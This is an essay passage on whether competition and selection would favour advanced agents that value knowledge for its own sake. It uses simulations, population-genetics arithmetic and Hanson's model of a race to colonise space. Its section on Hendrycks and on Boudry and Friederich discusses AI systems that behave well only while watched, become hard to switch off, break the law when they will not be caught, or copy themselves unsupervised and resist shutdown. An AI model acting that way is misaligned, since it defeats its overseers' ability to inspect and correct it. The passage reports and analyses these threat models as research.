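Suppose the animals can see only whether a pool is murky or clear. A murky pool has a 40 per cent chance of being just salty enough, which is worth 10. It has a 30 per cent chance of being far too salty and a 30 per cent chance of being far too fresh, both worth nothing. A clear pool is always slightly too salty, which is worth 6. The Truth animal reasons that a murky pool is most likely to be just salty enough, so it picks murky pools and gets 4 on average. The Fitness-only animal picks clear pools and gets 6.

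The Truth animal loses because it ignores the 60 per cent chance that its best guess is wrong, not because it knows too much, since both animals know the same odds. An agent that wanted an accurate picture of the world for its own sake could still use all the odds when it chose a pool. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) objects that fitness depends on truth here, because working out the average payoff requires knowing what the world might be like. A philosopher quoted by the blog Leiter Reports (2019) adds that the winning strategy in Hoffman's simulations accurately represents the payoffs.

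An agent with limited room for knowledge can still lose by learning the wrong things. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, gives an example that can be applied to asteroid mining. Suppose asteroids differ in whether they contain iron and whether they have a crater, and all four combinations are equally common. A miner that records only whether there is iron has one bit of information and always knows where to dig. A second miner records whether each asteroid has a crater, but records whether there is iron only for those that do. It has 1.5 bits on average, yet it can be right about the iron only 75 per cent of the time. If the first miner could also record craters without using any resources, it would do no worse, which agrees with Good's theorem about free evidence.

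Which information is useful to an agent depends on how many things it has to do, so this may be less bad than it looks for an agent that wants to know everything. A frog whose eggs need moderately salty water could do well with eyes that showed only whether a pool was suitable for eggs. But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it will sometimes starve, because it can't tell pools that are too fresh for its eggs from pools that are too salty.

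Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues simulated this problem in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). Each population had 1,000 agents, which saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. An agent's colour scheme stayed the same across tasks, but the agent always knew which task it faced and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents that gathered more had more offspring, whose colour schemes occasionally mutated. The researchers counted a colour scheme as accurate if every amount of one colour was smaller than every amount of the other.

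They simulated 1,000 populations for 1,500 generations with each number of tasks. Accurate colours became the most common scheme in only 8 per cent of populations with one task, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. Even with just two tasks, accurate colours became the most common scheme in every population if the tasks were very different, and in 91 per cent if their payoffs overlapped by about half.

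All the agents in these simulations had exactly two colours, so the winners had the same capacity for information as the losers. They used it to form a more general picture of the world. The result depends on the colours being fixed. Berke and colleagues accept that agents able to perceive more dimensions than they had tasks might specialise each dimension for a task. An advanced agent that could rebuild its sensors might do something similar.

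In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a theorem that covers both results. If an agent has to use one way of perceiving for all its tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions that matter to at least one task, within the agent's capacity. The others can be lost without harm. A single task can leave the agent with a crude but useful picture, which becomes more accurate as the tasks become more varied.

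A paperclip agent has one terminal goal, but to achieve it the agent has to find iron, repair its machines and guess what its rivals will do. It therefore needs a fairly accurate picture of the world, whether or not it values accuracy. It may also gain from some facts that look useless. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* (Angelucci et al.) argues that in a changing environment such facts increase fitness, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, a knowledge-seeking agent fills space with records, of craters for example, that it could have used for iron.

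*When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* (Max-Planck-Institut für Evolutionsbiologie, 2026) reports that evolution may favour less precise decisions in strategic situations with other agents, where being less sensitive to one's own gains can be an advantage in the long run. The agent that rewrote itself to refuse anything less than 40 tonnes of iron gained in a similar way.

### When little useful remains to be found

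*Technological maturity* is the stage at which agents have found nearly all the useful technology that physics allows. The commenter who raised the bounded-rationality objection thought agents might eventually reach this stage, though nobody knows how far away it is. An agent that reached it would have much less reason to seek knowledge as a means to other goals, because it could copy a finished design for a mine or a spacecraft instead of inventing a better one. The commenter feared that the winners would then be locusts with only enough intelligence to spread and consume.

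An agent that knows every law of physics would still have useful questions to answer, such as whether a mine has flooded or a rival has launched a fleet. A chess player can know all the rules without knowing what her opponent will do next, and two fully mature rivals might likewise keep devoting substantial resources to outthinking each other. The need to discover new laws and methods would probably fade long before the need to monitor events and rivals.

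Suppose the return to thinking eventually falls to 2√c. The best *c* is then only 1, which leaves one unit a year for growth. A paperclip agent that had been spending 100 would switch off most of its laboratories. A knowledge-seeking agent might want to keep its own running, because it still hasn't worked out the history of every dead star. Overspending by three units would now stop its growth altogether, whereas under the original return of 10√c, overspending by 11 units would only have cut its growth from 25 units a year to 24.

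## Does selection act on advanced agents at all?

An agent that spends too much on its laboratories falls behind only if it has rivals. Its losses affect how common different terminal goals are only if those rivals pass on their own goals. Both conditions have mostly been assumed in the arguments so far.

### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes or death, so they can apply to more than living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to languages, car designs and legal systems as well as animals, and argues that AI systems will meet all three.

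The selection claim requires the conditions for selection to hold for terminal goals in particular. A firm might run a million copies of one program, with some planning mines and others designing telescopes. If every copy has the same terminal goal, such as making paperclips, the copies differ only in their tasks, so selection among them can't make any terminal goal more common.

Hendrycks takes a stricter version of the third condition from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait has to be part of the reason its bearers spread. If the richest firm in the world happened to build curious agents, those agents would multiply because of the firm's money, not because of their curiosity.

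The *Price equation*, a general formula for how a trait's average changes in a population, combines the three conditions. Let *z* be 1 for an agent that values knowledge terminally and 0 for any other agent, let *w* be the factor by which the agent multiplies in a generation, and let *d* be the average difference in *z* between the agent's successors and the agent itself. Then

change in share = [Cov(w, z) + average of (w × d)] / average of w

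The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents that value knowledge terminally multiply faster. The second term covers goals that change in copying.

Suppose knowledge-seeking agents make up half the population and leave an average of 1.02 successors each, while the rest leave 1. The covariance is 0.005, the average of *w* is 1.01, and the knowledge-seeking share rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. If one in a hundred of the knowledge-seeking agents' successors has a different goal, the second term is −0.0051 and the share instead falls to 49.99 per cent, so a 1 per cent copying error is enough to cancel a 2 per cent growth advantage.

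Hendrycks considers the inheritance condition easy to meet, because developers adapt old systems and reuse their data and training methods, and agents could imitate one another. But useful methods may spread more easily than goals. When a paperclip agent copies a knowledge-seeking agent's telescope, it makes telescopes more common without spreading the love of knowledge. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection explains less about technology in general than about animals that inherit only from their parents, because companies constantly borrow from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent.

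### Competition among firms and armies

Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armed forces to favour selfish AI systems. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. Hendrycks expects the second system to do better and other companies to copy it.

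Another of his examples involves no bad instructions. An operator has two systems, one easy to switch off and one so involved in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. If the operator has to get rid of one, it will probably be the easy one. Over time, the systems that remain are the ones that are hard to remove.

War could make the pressure worse. Hendrycks imagines leaders who expect certain defeat unless they give their weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. If they are sure to win as long as they keep control, and regard losing control as less than ten times as bad as defeat, they have reason to go ahead. Each side can reason like this even while hoping that nobody builds such weapons.

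He also thinks the trend has already begun. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The systems that replaced such programs learn their own methods, which makes them more capable but harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up some control for performance, but weaker evidence of selection for selfishness, since a system can be hard to understand without doing anything to preserve itself.

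### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Their counterexample is dog breeding, which also meets the conditions: dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. A dog that attacks people is likely to die young or have no offspring, so most breeds are far gentler than wolves. Some breeders have wanted fierce dogs and got them, so the outcome depends on what the breeder is looking for.

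Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems so far to be domesticated by that standard. They point out that GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build and release, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed its systems to kill, but they would still have the traits the army chose.

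Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices are one of the ways natural selection works. He adds that anyone who thinks selection will be weak has to argue that systems will adapt slowly, few different ones will exist, and they won't compete much.

That list leaves out what the competition rewards. Airlines compete hard, yet Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and partly because governments regulate them. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Strong selection can therefore work against dangerous designs.

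The comparison is less reassuring where buyers can't see the danger. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a system that behaves well only while people are watching may keep its customers. Hendrycks observes that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because aggressive people often behave themselves when they might get caught. Boudry and Friederich answer that concealment could explain how selfishness survives but not how it begins, since a system must already be selfish to hide it. For selection to have produced the trait, many generations of systems would have to become slightly more selfish without their designers noticing and reacting, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

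If Hendrycks is right, developers with strict safeguards should lose customers to developers with looser ones, and the most widely used systems should become harder to inspect and to switch off, even when nearly everyone involved would prefer the opposite. If Boudry and Friederich are right, systems that deceive or resist their users should lose their place in the market, and safety should improve after accidents. Selfish systems should become common mainly where people have stopped controlling which systems get copied. (A later section looks at how people choose among AI models now.)

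The two sides agree on that last case. Animals that escape and breed without human control go feral, and Boudry and Friederich think AI systems could do the same if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for processors and money. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. Such systems might well come to resist being switched off. Boudry writes in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, that Hendrycks's paper led him to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while his co-author now worries less about them but still worries about other dangers from AI.

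Neither account does much to support claim C, that agents which value knowledge for its own sake gain ground on those that use it as a means. If the owner of a steelworks discovers that her planning system spends a tenth of its time on the history of dead stars, she will probably replace it. Feral systems would need to get and keep processors, which a paperclip agent can do too. Hendrycks does suggest that a paperclip maximiser would fare badly among rivals without such a "senseless" obsession, but this is true only if it makes paperclips during the competition rather than afterwards.

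### Agents that design their successors

Advanced agents might escape human control without facing natural selection the way wild animals do. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent system would leave its development to blind trial and error when it could design its successors. They expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases, much as it already matters less for farm animals.

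Foresight would change how new designs arise and let an agent reject a successor with the wrong goal. But one careful family of agents could still outgrow another. Suppose a paperclip agent and a staple agent both plan every successor in detail, and the staple agent grows faster because its goal lets it use cheaper factories. Staple agents will become more common, though nobody planned for that and no agent changed its goal. Boudry and Friederich accept that deliberate choice can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They argue against the blind kind of selection that made animals selfish, and their argument doesn't rule out differences in growth between lineages that plan ahead.

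### Goals that copy perfectly

People are bad at passing on their goals, but Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that artificial systems able to do nearly all human work could preserve even very complicated values indefinitely. Such systems need not age, could correct errors in their stored data, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted.

Keeping several copies is a simple way to correct errors. Suppose a description of a goal is a million bits long, and each bit in each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping in a year. Once a year the agent compares its copies and resets each bit to the value most copies have.

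| Copies | Errors left after the yearly check |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 a year |
| 3 | about 3 a year |
| 5 | about 1 every 100 years |
| 7 | about 1 every 29,000 years |
| 9 | about 1 every 8 million years |

Nine copies of a million bits take up very little space, so storage errors need not be much of a problem for an advanced agent. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the program that compares them, or a rival's virus, could damage all nine at once. Even if a successor inherited a perfect description of a paperclip, it could interpret that description differently after a revolution in physics.

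Living cells also correct their copying errors, but they miss some, and natural selection depends on the ones they miss. If advanced agents missed none, copying would produce no new terminal goals, but selection could still act on the goals present at the start. In a population of only paperclip agents and staple agents, knowledge-seeking agents would never arise, however large their advantage would have been. But if one agent in a million valued knowledge terminally and grew faster because of it, its descendants could eventually hold most of the resources. Accurate copying would help them by preventing errors that would cancel their advantage.

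This makes the first generation of advanced agents unusually important, because their builders choose the goals that selection acts on. Those goals may not include knowledge for its own sake.

### When values and competition come apart

Some writers on the long-term future expect values and competition to *decouple*, so that an agent's values would stop affecting how much influence it gains. This could happen if a single system improved itself very quickly, kept its goal throughout, and took control before anyone could compete with it. It could also happen if all agents in an economy grew at the same pace and each built successors with exactly its own goal. Each goal would then keep its initial share of the resources. Equal growth depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, that an agent can copy any rival's way of gaining influence.

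The main reason for doubt is that checking a successor's goal takes time and resources. Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy to spend on successors. A fully checked successor takes 10 units and an unchecked one takes 5, so the agent can make 10 successors that certainly share its goal or 20 that may not. If 60 per cent of the unchecked successors keep the goal, the agent gets 12 that share it, so even an agent devoted to its goal might skip the checks. It would also create 8 agents with other goals, which adds new variation to the population. If only 40 per cent keep the goal, the agent gets 8 that share it and does better to check.

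A broad goal can give an agent more successors and still end up rarer than a narrow goal. An agent that wanted as much intelligence as possible, of any kind, could accept almost any clever successor and would never need to check its goals. In the 40 per cent case, it would have 20 successors and a paperclip agent would have 10. But only 8 of the 20 would value intelligence for its own sake, while all 10 of the paperclip agent's successors would want paperclips.

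Agents probably gain most from haste where many resources are unclaimed, since an agent that arrives late may find nothing left. Once everything has an owner, agents have less to gain by multiplying quickly and can be more careful. Goals might therefore change a good deal while agents spread into new territory and much less afterwards.

### Ways to end the competition

Decoupling makes terminal goals irrelevant to the competition but doesn't end it. Assadi, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers how it might end. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Thousands of years later nearly everyone farmed, although humanity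 had never decided to.

According to Assadi, avoiding such a future requires at least one of three things. The first is a *world government*, which could ban harmful practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. It could form by agreement or by conquest, perhaps after one country's economy suddenly outgrew the others. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 to 15 per cent of world output, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. That looks a little high. The same gain relative to the rest of the world would take a country from 15 to about 75 per cent, though that might be enough.

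*Strong multilateral coordination* would let independent powers restrain themselves without a government over them. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this on a small scale in the 1970s. They limited licences, assigned numbered fishing spots by lot, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. They also policed the system themselves. Advanced agents might coordinate better than people if they could show each other their plans or build machines to enforce their treaties, but they might also be better at cheating. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

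The third possibility is a *strong defensive advantage*, which would let an agent ignore its competitors because they couldn't take what it had. For a long time, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers in this way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another.

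Claim D is that knowledge-seeking agents end up holding most resources, and an agent's share can shrink even if its defences protect everything it already holds. An agent that is perfectly safe in its own galaxy can still end up with a small share of all resources if another agent settles a thousand empty galaxies. Selection on agents' shares of resources therefore continues until no unclaimed resources remain within reach.

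Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't offer numbers, so the ones here are invented. If each condition has a 30 per cent chance of coming about when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If a world that couldn't form a government would also be bad at coordinating, the second chance might be only 10 per cent, and the bound would rise to about 44 per cent. To get the bound below 1 per cent with equal chances, each condition would need a probability of just over 78 per cent. This is roughly Assadi's point, that anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility has to be quite confident about the distant future.

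These figures assume that humanity or its chosen successors survive long enough. If there is a 10 per cent chance (also an invented figure) that extinction or an uncontrolled AI takeover comes first, the 34 per cent falls to about 31 per cent. This is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition, or might deliberately allow some.

The bound also covers evolutionary futures regardless of which agents win. A universe full of locusts, which want only to expand and consume, would count as one. So the 34 per cent can't be a lower bound on D, which also requires that competition favour agents that value knowledge terminally.

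The selection claim also has a timing problem. Assadi argues that technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out institutions thoroughly, because the conditions that favour an institution disappear before it can take over. If technology stopped changing, selection would have enough time, but research for its own sake would then be most wasteful.

### When only one agent is left

If one agent becomes a singleton, with no rival able to challenge it, there is no other agent to grow faster or slower, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero whatever the singleton wants. A singleton that wants paperclips could still come to value knowledge for its own sake, through damage or by thinking about its goal, but selection would not have caused the change.

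*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that a singleton must still think constantly to stay secure, partly about threats that it can't fully model.

How much new thinking this takes is open to dispute. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, argues that a worldwide dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid the changes that threaten us". Caplan was writing about human governments, though, and a singleton governing a galaxy would also face exploding stars, which a ban on change wouldn't prevent.

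Suppose the essay is right and safety requires a tenth of the singleton's processors. A paperclip singleton will set them aside because a successful rebellion would stop its paperclip production, and a singleton that values knowledge will set aside the same tenth to protect its research. Neglecting safety would be equally dangerous for both, so the danger favours neither terminal goal.

Selection might also return when civilisations from different planets meet, because competition can then begin again. Assadi credits this observation to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. By the time they met, singletons that neglected their defences might have collapsed, and the survivors would be good at watching for trouble, whatever their goals. The survivors would then be rivals, and any difference in how fast they could grow would start to matter.

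A singleton could also contain a population, since it would probably work through many subordinate agents. Hendrycks points out that subordinates often have aims of their own. Departments in a large company, for example, try to make the rest of the company depend on them. A research department that always found more to study could keep asking for more processors and gradually take them from the paperclip factories. But the singleton decides which departments get processors, much as a dog breeder decides which dogs breed. If it can tell that a department has started to study things for their own sake, it has good reason to shrink that department.

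Finally, the singleton might not last. Assadi mentions the economist Robin Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would slowly decay, as old firms and old software seem to. If a paperclip singleton broke up, its parts would begin competing, and Lewontin's conditions could hold again. But if the singleton had copied its goal accurately into every part, selection would have no knowledge-seeking agents to favour.

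## How strong selection must be to matter

Even when agents compete, pass on their goals and grow at different rates, the fastest-growing type may end up with very few resources, because it gains too slowly or dies out by chance while it is rare. Getting from claim C, that knowledge-seeking agents gain ground, to claim D, that they end up holding most resources, therefore takes some arithmetic.

### From a growth advantage to a forecast

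If two types of agent grow exponentially and don't affect each other, the logarithm of the ratio between them changes by the same amount every generation. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives this for competing lines of cells. With P and Q for the sizes of the two types and s for the difference in their growth rates,

ln(P/Q) after t generations = ln(P/Q) at the start + s × t

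When a type grows from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, its ratio to the rest of the population rises from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the change takes about 9.2/s generations.

| Growth advantage per generation (s) | Generations to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 920 |
| 0.001 | 9,200 |
| One in a million | 9.2 million |
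| One in a trillion | 9.2 trillion |

How rare a type is at the start matters less than whether it has even a small advantage. At s = 0.01, a type that begins as one in a million needs about 1,840 generations to reach 99 per cent, only twice as long as a type that begins at 1 per cent. But early growth is easy to miss, because the type that begins at 1 per cent is still at only 2.7 per cent after 100 generations.

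The same calculation applies to the earlier contest, in which a paperclip agent grew at 10 per cent a period and a knowledge-seeking agent at 8 per cent. The logarithms of their growth factors, 1.10 and 1.08, differ by about 0.018, so paperclip agents would need some 500 periods to go from a 1 per cent share to 99 per cent.

*On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives conditions under which the selection coefficient, s, stays constant: crowding must not change the advantage, and the types must not interact. Advanced agents would probably break the second condition by copying each other's methods. Suppose two types start with equal shares of the population, one has an advantage of 0.01 per generation, and the other copies its methods after 50 generations. The first type's share will have reached 62 per cent by then and will stop growing.

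### Luck

In a standard model of chance in evolution, a fixed number of successors replaces the population each generation, and luck partly decides whose successors they are. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how likely a type is to take over completely. He did most of his sums for organisms with two copies of each gene, but his general formula also covers asexual ones. *fixation of new alleles* gives the version for populations with one copy:

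P(takeover) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here N is the number of agents and p is the type's starting share. If there is no advantage, the chance of takeover is simply p. For a single agent of a new type, the formula gives:

| Number of agents | Chance of takeover with no advantage | Chance with s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

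Among 10,000 agents, the advantage makes takeover about 200 times as likely, though the new type still dies out 98 per cent of the time. Among ten agents, the advantage hardly matters. Even an agent that grows 1 per cent more slowly than the other nine takes over 9.1 per cent of the time. So in a world of few agents, luck and starting position largely decide the outcome.

Selection starts to outweigh luck when the number of agents is well above 1/(2s), where s is the favoured type's advantage. This threshold is 50 agents for an advantage of 0.01 and 500 billion for an advantage of one in a trillion. In a population well above the threshold, a favoured type is fairly safe from dying out once it has survived the early period when it is rare. With 1,000 agents and s = 0.01, it has an even chance of taking over once it reaches 3.5 per cent of the population.

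N has to count whatever succeeds or fails independently. If ten agents each own a billion factories, accidents at single factories would average out, so chance may affect these agents less than it would ten bacteria. But a lost war or a bad strategy could hit all of one agent's factories at once, and N would then be closer to ten.

The model also assumes that the population stays the same size. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* calculates that a slightly favoured newcomer has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving no successors in its first generation. This chance becomes negligible if the newcomer immediately makes the population much larger. An agent that discovered a large new source of energy might avoid dying out early by chance in this way.

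A fluctuating advantage helps a type less than a steady one with the same average. Kimura considers a type that starts at 1 per cent of a huge population and whose advantage has an average one-tenth as large as its variance. An average of 0.01 with typical swings of 0.32 either way would fit. The type takes over only about 3 per cent of the time, whereas a steady advantage of 0.01 would make takeover practically certain. A love of research could easily give an agent a fluctuating advantage, helping it hugely after a breakthrough and holding it back between breakthroughs.

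### The edge of a growing territory

Luck has an especially strong effect where a population is spreading, because only the few individuals near the edge leave descendants further out. According to *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), a spreading population quickly splits into sectors that each contain a single type. In *Life at the front of an expanding population* (2008), Hallatschek found that favoured types tend to widen their sectors, but harmful types can also "surf" the edge for a while and become unusually common.

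A favoured sector widens slowly on a growing circle, because the circle keeps getting bigger. *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers* (2014) gives an equation for this. If the edge moves outwards at speed v and each side of the sector advances sideways at speed u, then

sector angle = starting angle + (2u/v) × ln(radius now / radius at the start)

Suppose u is 5 per cent of v. If the radius grows a billionfold, say from 10 light-years to 10 billion, the sector widens by about 2.1 radians, or a third of the circle. A sector that starts out tiny would fill the whole circle only after the radius had grown by a factor of about 10²⁷. The equation leaves out the bulge that forms where the favoured type moves outwards faster, so it probably understates the gain for a type whose advantage is speed.

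### Hanson's race to the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) is the best-known attempt to apply selection to advanced agents in space, and it concerns speed. It models colonists who send out "seeds", which land at oases such as stars, build up resources and launch more seeds. Hanson assumed that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, that technology has stopped improving, that colonists vary enough and act independently enough for selection to work on their behaviour, and that the race has gone on for a very long time.

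The number of successors a colony can expect is the number of seeds it launches multiplied by each seed's chance of surviving. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds after a century and one in 500 survives, it can expect two successors. Another colony could launch 500 seeds sooner, continue its line with one successor, and pull ahead. Colonies at the leading edge therefore shorten their wait until, on average, only one seed from each survives.

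This makes colonists willing to put enormous resources into better seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion arrives, halving the danger lets one in a million arrive. It would then be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each improved seed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

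The winners in this model value staying at the front and seek knowledge only where it helps them stay there. As space fills up, seeds use more resources to find out which oases are still free. If 90 per cent of oases are occupied, a seed that picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding a free one. If it first rules out nine-tenths of the occupied oases and none of the free ones, its chance rises to 53 per cent.

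Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) listed the main conditions as colonists' personalities varying enough, those personalities being stable enough, and there being enough generations of colonisation. He gave his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim, and claim D would need the assumptions to apply to much more than 5 per cent of any population.

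### A trillionth slower

In 2012 a critic of this picture asked how much speed a probe would lose by having some other goal. The critic imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill star systems with happy people, and the other consists of locusts.

Any such probe needs perhaps many exabytes of information to navigate and to build things on arrival (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that. The rest of the probe could weigh thousands of times as much as its data, so the critic suggested that the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. While the locusts travelled 10,000,000,000 light-years, the other civilisation would travel 9,999,999,999.99. Differences in the spacing of stars, or a few collisions, would matter far more.

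The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The happier civilisation is patient enough to expand at nearly full speed first and create happy lives later.
- Its goal takes up very little room, or its home planet can send the details later.
- Its probes keep the goal, which error-correcting copies make easier.
- Neither side begins with a large lead in time or resources.
- Random delays are larger than the delay the goal causes.
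- Whoever reaches a star system first can hold it, or at least use it before losing it.
- The reachable universe is finite.

The last assumption matters because even a trillionth would eventually be too much. In the critic's example, the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones after a journey of a trillion trillion light-years. But the expansion of the universe makes most galaxies permanently unreachable. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, even at the speed of light.

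The speed difference would be decisive if it were a thousand times larger than a trillionth. Suppose the civilisations start 10 light-years apart, launch at the same moment and fly straight to their targets without mishap. At 10 billion light-years, a trillionth more speed puts the locusts a hundredth of a light-year ahead, which wins them about 50.05 per cent of the galaxies at that distance. A billionth more speed would put them 10 light-years ahead, enough to cancel the other side's head start even towards galaxies on its own side of the sky. The locusts would then reach practically every galaxy at that distance first.

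So the estimate can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand unless something else also affects who arrives first, and something probably would. If random delays on different routes varied by thousands of years, a ten-year lead would seldom decide who arrived first. The other civilisation could also cancel the lead by launching ten years earlier.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of stops. Sandberg notes that Hanson's model has many short hops, and so many generations of selection, whereas long-range colonisation might need only a few. He suggests that stops about 100 million parsecs apart may be reasonable for journeys between galaxies. That would mean about 47 hops to the edge of the reachable universe, and a type would need an advantage of about 0.2 per hop to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. If knowledge-seeking agents grew 1 per cent more per hop than paperclip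 agents, they would go from half the population to about 62 per cent.

### Patience, mutation and defence

Replying to the critic in the comments, Hanson agreed that colonists who control a large share of the early frontier can control a large share of the unburned resources later. But he said they must first compete as hard as everyone else, and use an oasis for other things only once it has fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The critic answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

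Hanson also pointed to his 2008 chapter, which partly supports the critic. He argues there that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind to develop an oasis. Selection at the frontier works "only weakly" against leaving colonists behind, so the habits of those who stay could be fairly arbitrary. Most colonised space eventually lies far behind the frontier, and claim D is about most resources. Strong selection for speed could therefore leave the goals of those who hold most resources mostly to chance.

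Another commenter was less confident. Some probes' goals might mutate into goals that spread better, and someone would have to build probes to create happiness for no personal gain. The commenter also worried that colonists might have to put everything they had into attack or defence. The critic replied that stars are far apart, and that even owners who couldn't hold a system for trillions of years could use its resources quickly.

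A third commenter expected colonists who fell behind to do research and beam the results to the front with lasers. This would give knowledge a lasting use in the race, but the results might arrive very late. If the front moves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a signal sent from a laboratory 1,000 light-years behind it takes 100,000 years to catch up.

### Burning galaxies for speed

Carrying a goal may slow an agent very little, but refusing to burn resources could slow it a lot. The critic's examples of such burning include taking solar systems apart to build rockets, and dismantling clusters of galaxies for telescopes that would help the front move very slightly faster. The critic expected the happier civilisation to burn as much as the locusts while there was still plenty of space to win, and to stop as space filled up, because nobody would gain by burning what was left.

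A participant in a later discussion offered a small model of how many resources rivals would burn in competition. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning resources from the first. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total resources burned. If both want to own as much as possible at the end, each does best to burn half of what it has, and each finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy.

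If one player is a locust that burns everything it has, the other does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy. The locust finishes with 0.71 of a galaxy and the other player with 0.59. This gives the locust a growth advantage of about 0.19 in one round, almost the 0.2 that a type would need over 47 hops.

The model assumes that more burning always wins more territory, which may be false. Sandberg calculates that if a fraction f of some material becomes probes and the rest becomes perfectly efficient fuel, the probes' speed is

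v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. With 90 per cent of the material as fuel, probes reach 99.5 per cent of the speed of light. With 99 per cent, they reach 99.995 per cent. Each kilogram of probe then needs eleven times as much fuel to go half a per cent faster.

Those diminishing returns wouldn't stop the race by themselves. Over a billion light-years, even the last 0.005 per cent of speed saves about 50,000 years. A physical limit on speed might stop it, because dust and radiation can destroy fast probes. Sandberg concludes that reaching the highest practical speed would use very few resources compared with those in the space an agent could reach, and that his calculations don't suggest great waste. He allows exceptions where an agent needs huge numbers of probes to get one through, or where rivals at the speed limit launch extra probes to improve their chances of winning.

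Starting position matters a great deal in his analysis. If two groups start from the same place and can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to every target and win them all. But a poorer group can win by surprise. In one of his examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sets out for a target 200 light-years away and takes 240 years. The other group would need 361 years if it set out directly, but it can arrive after 214 by gathering resources nearby first. The richer group loses only because it didn't also gather resources before setting out.

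Research before launch can also be worth the delay. Sandberg finds that, over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting about a year to gain one part in a billion in speed. This supports claim B but not claim C, because an agent that launched without doing research could lose to one that spent a decade on it, whatever either agent wanted.

### Attack and defence in space

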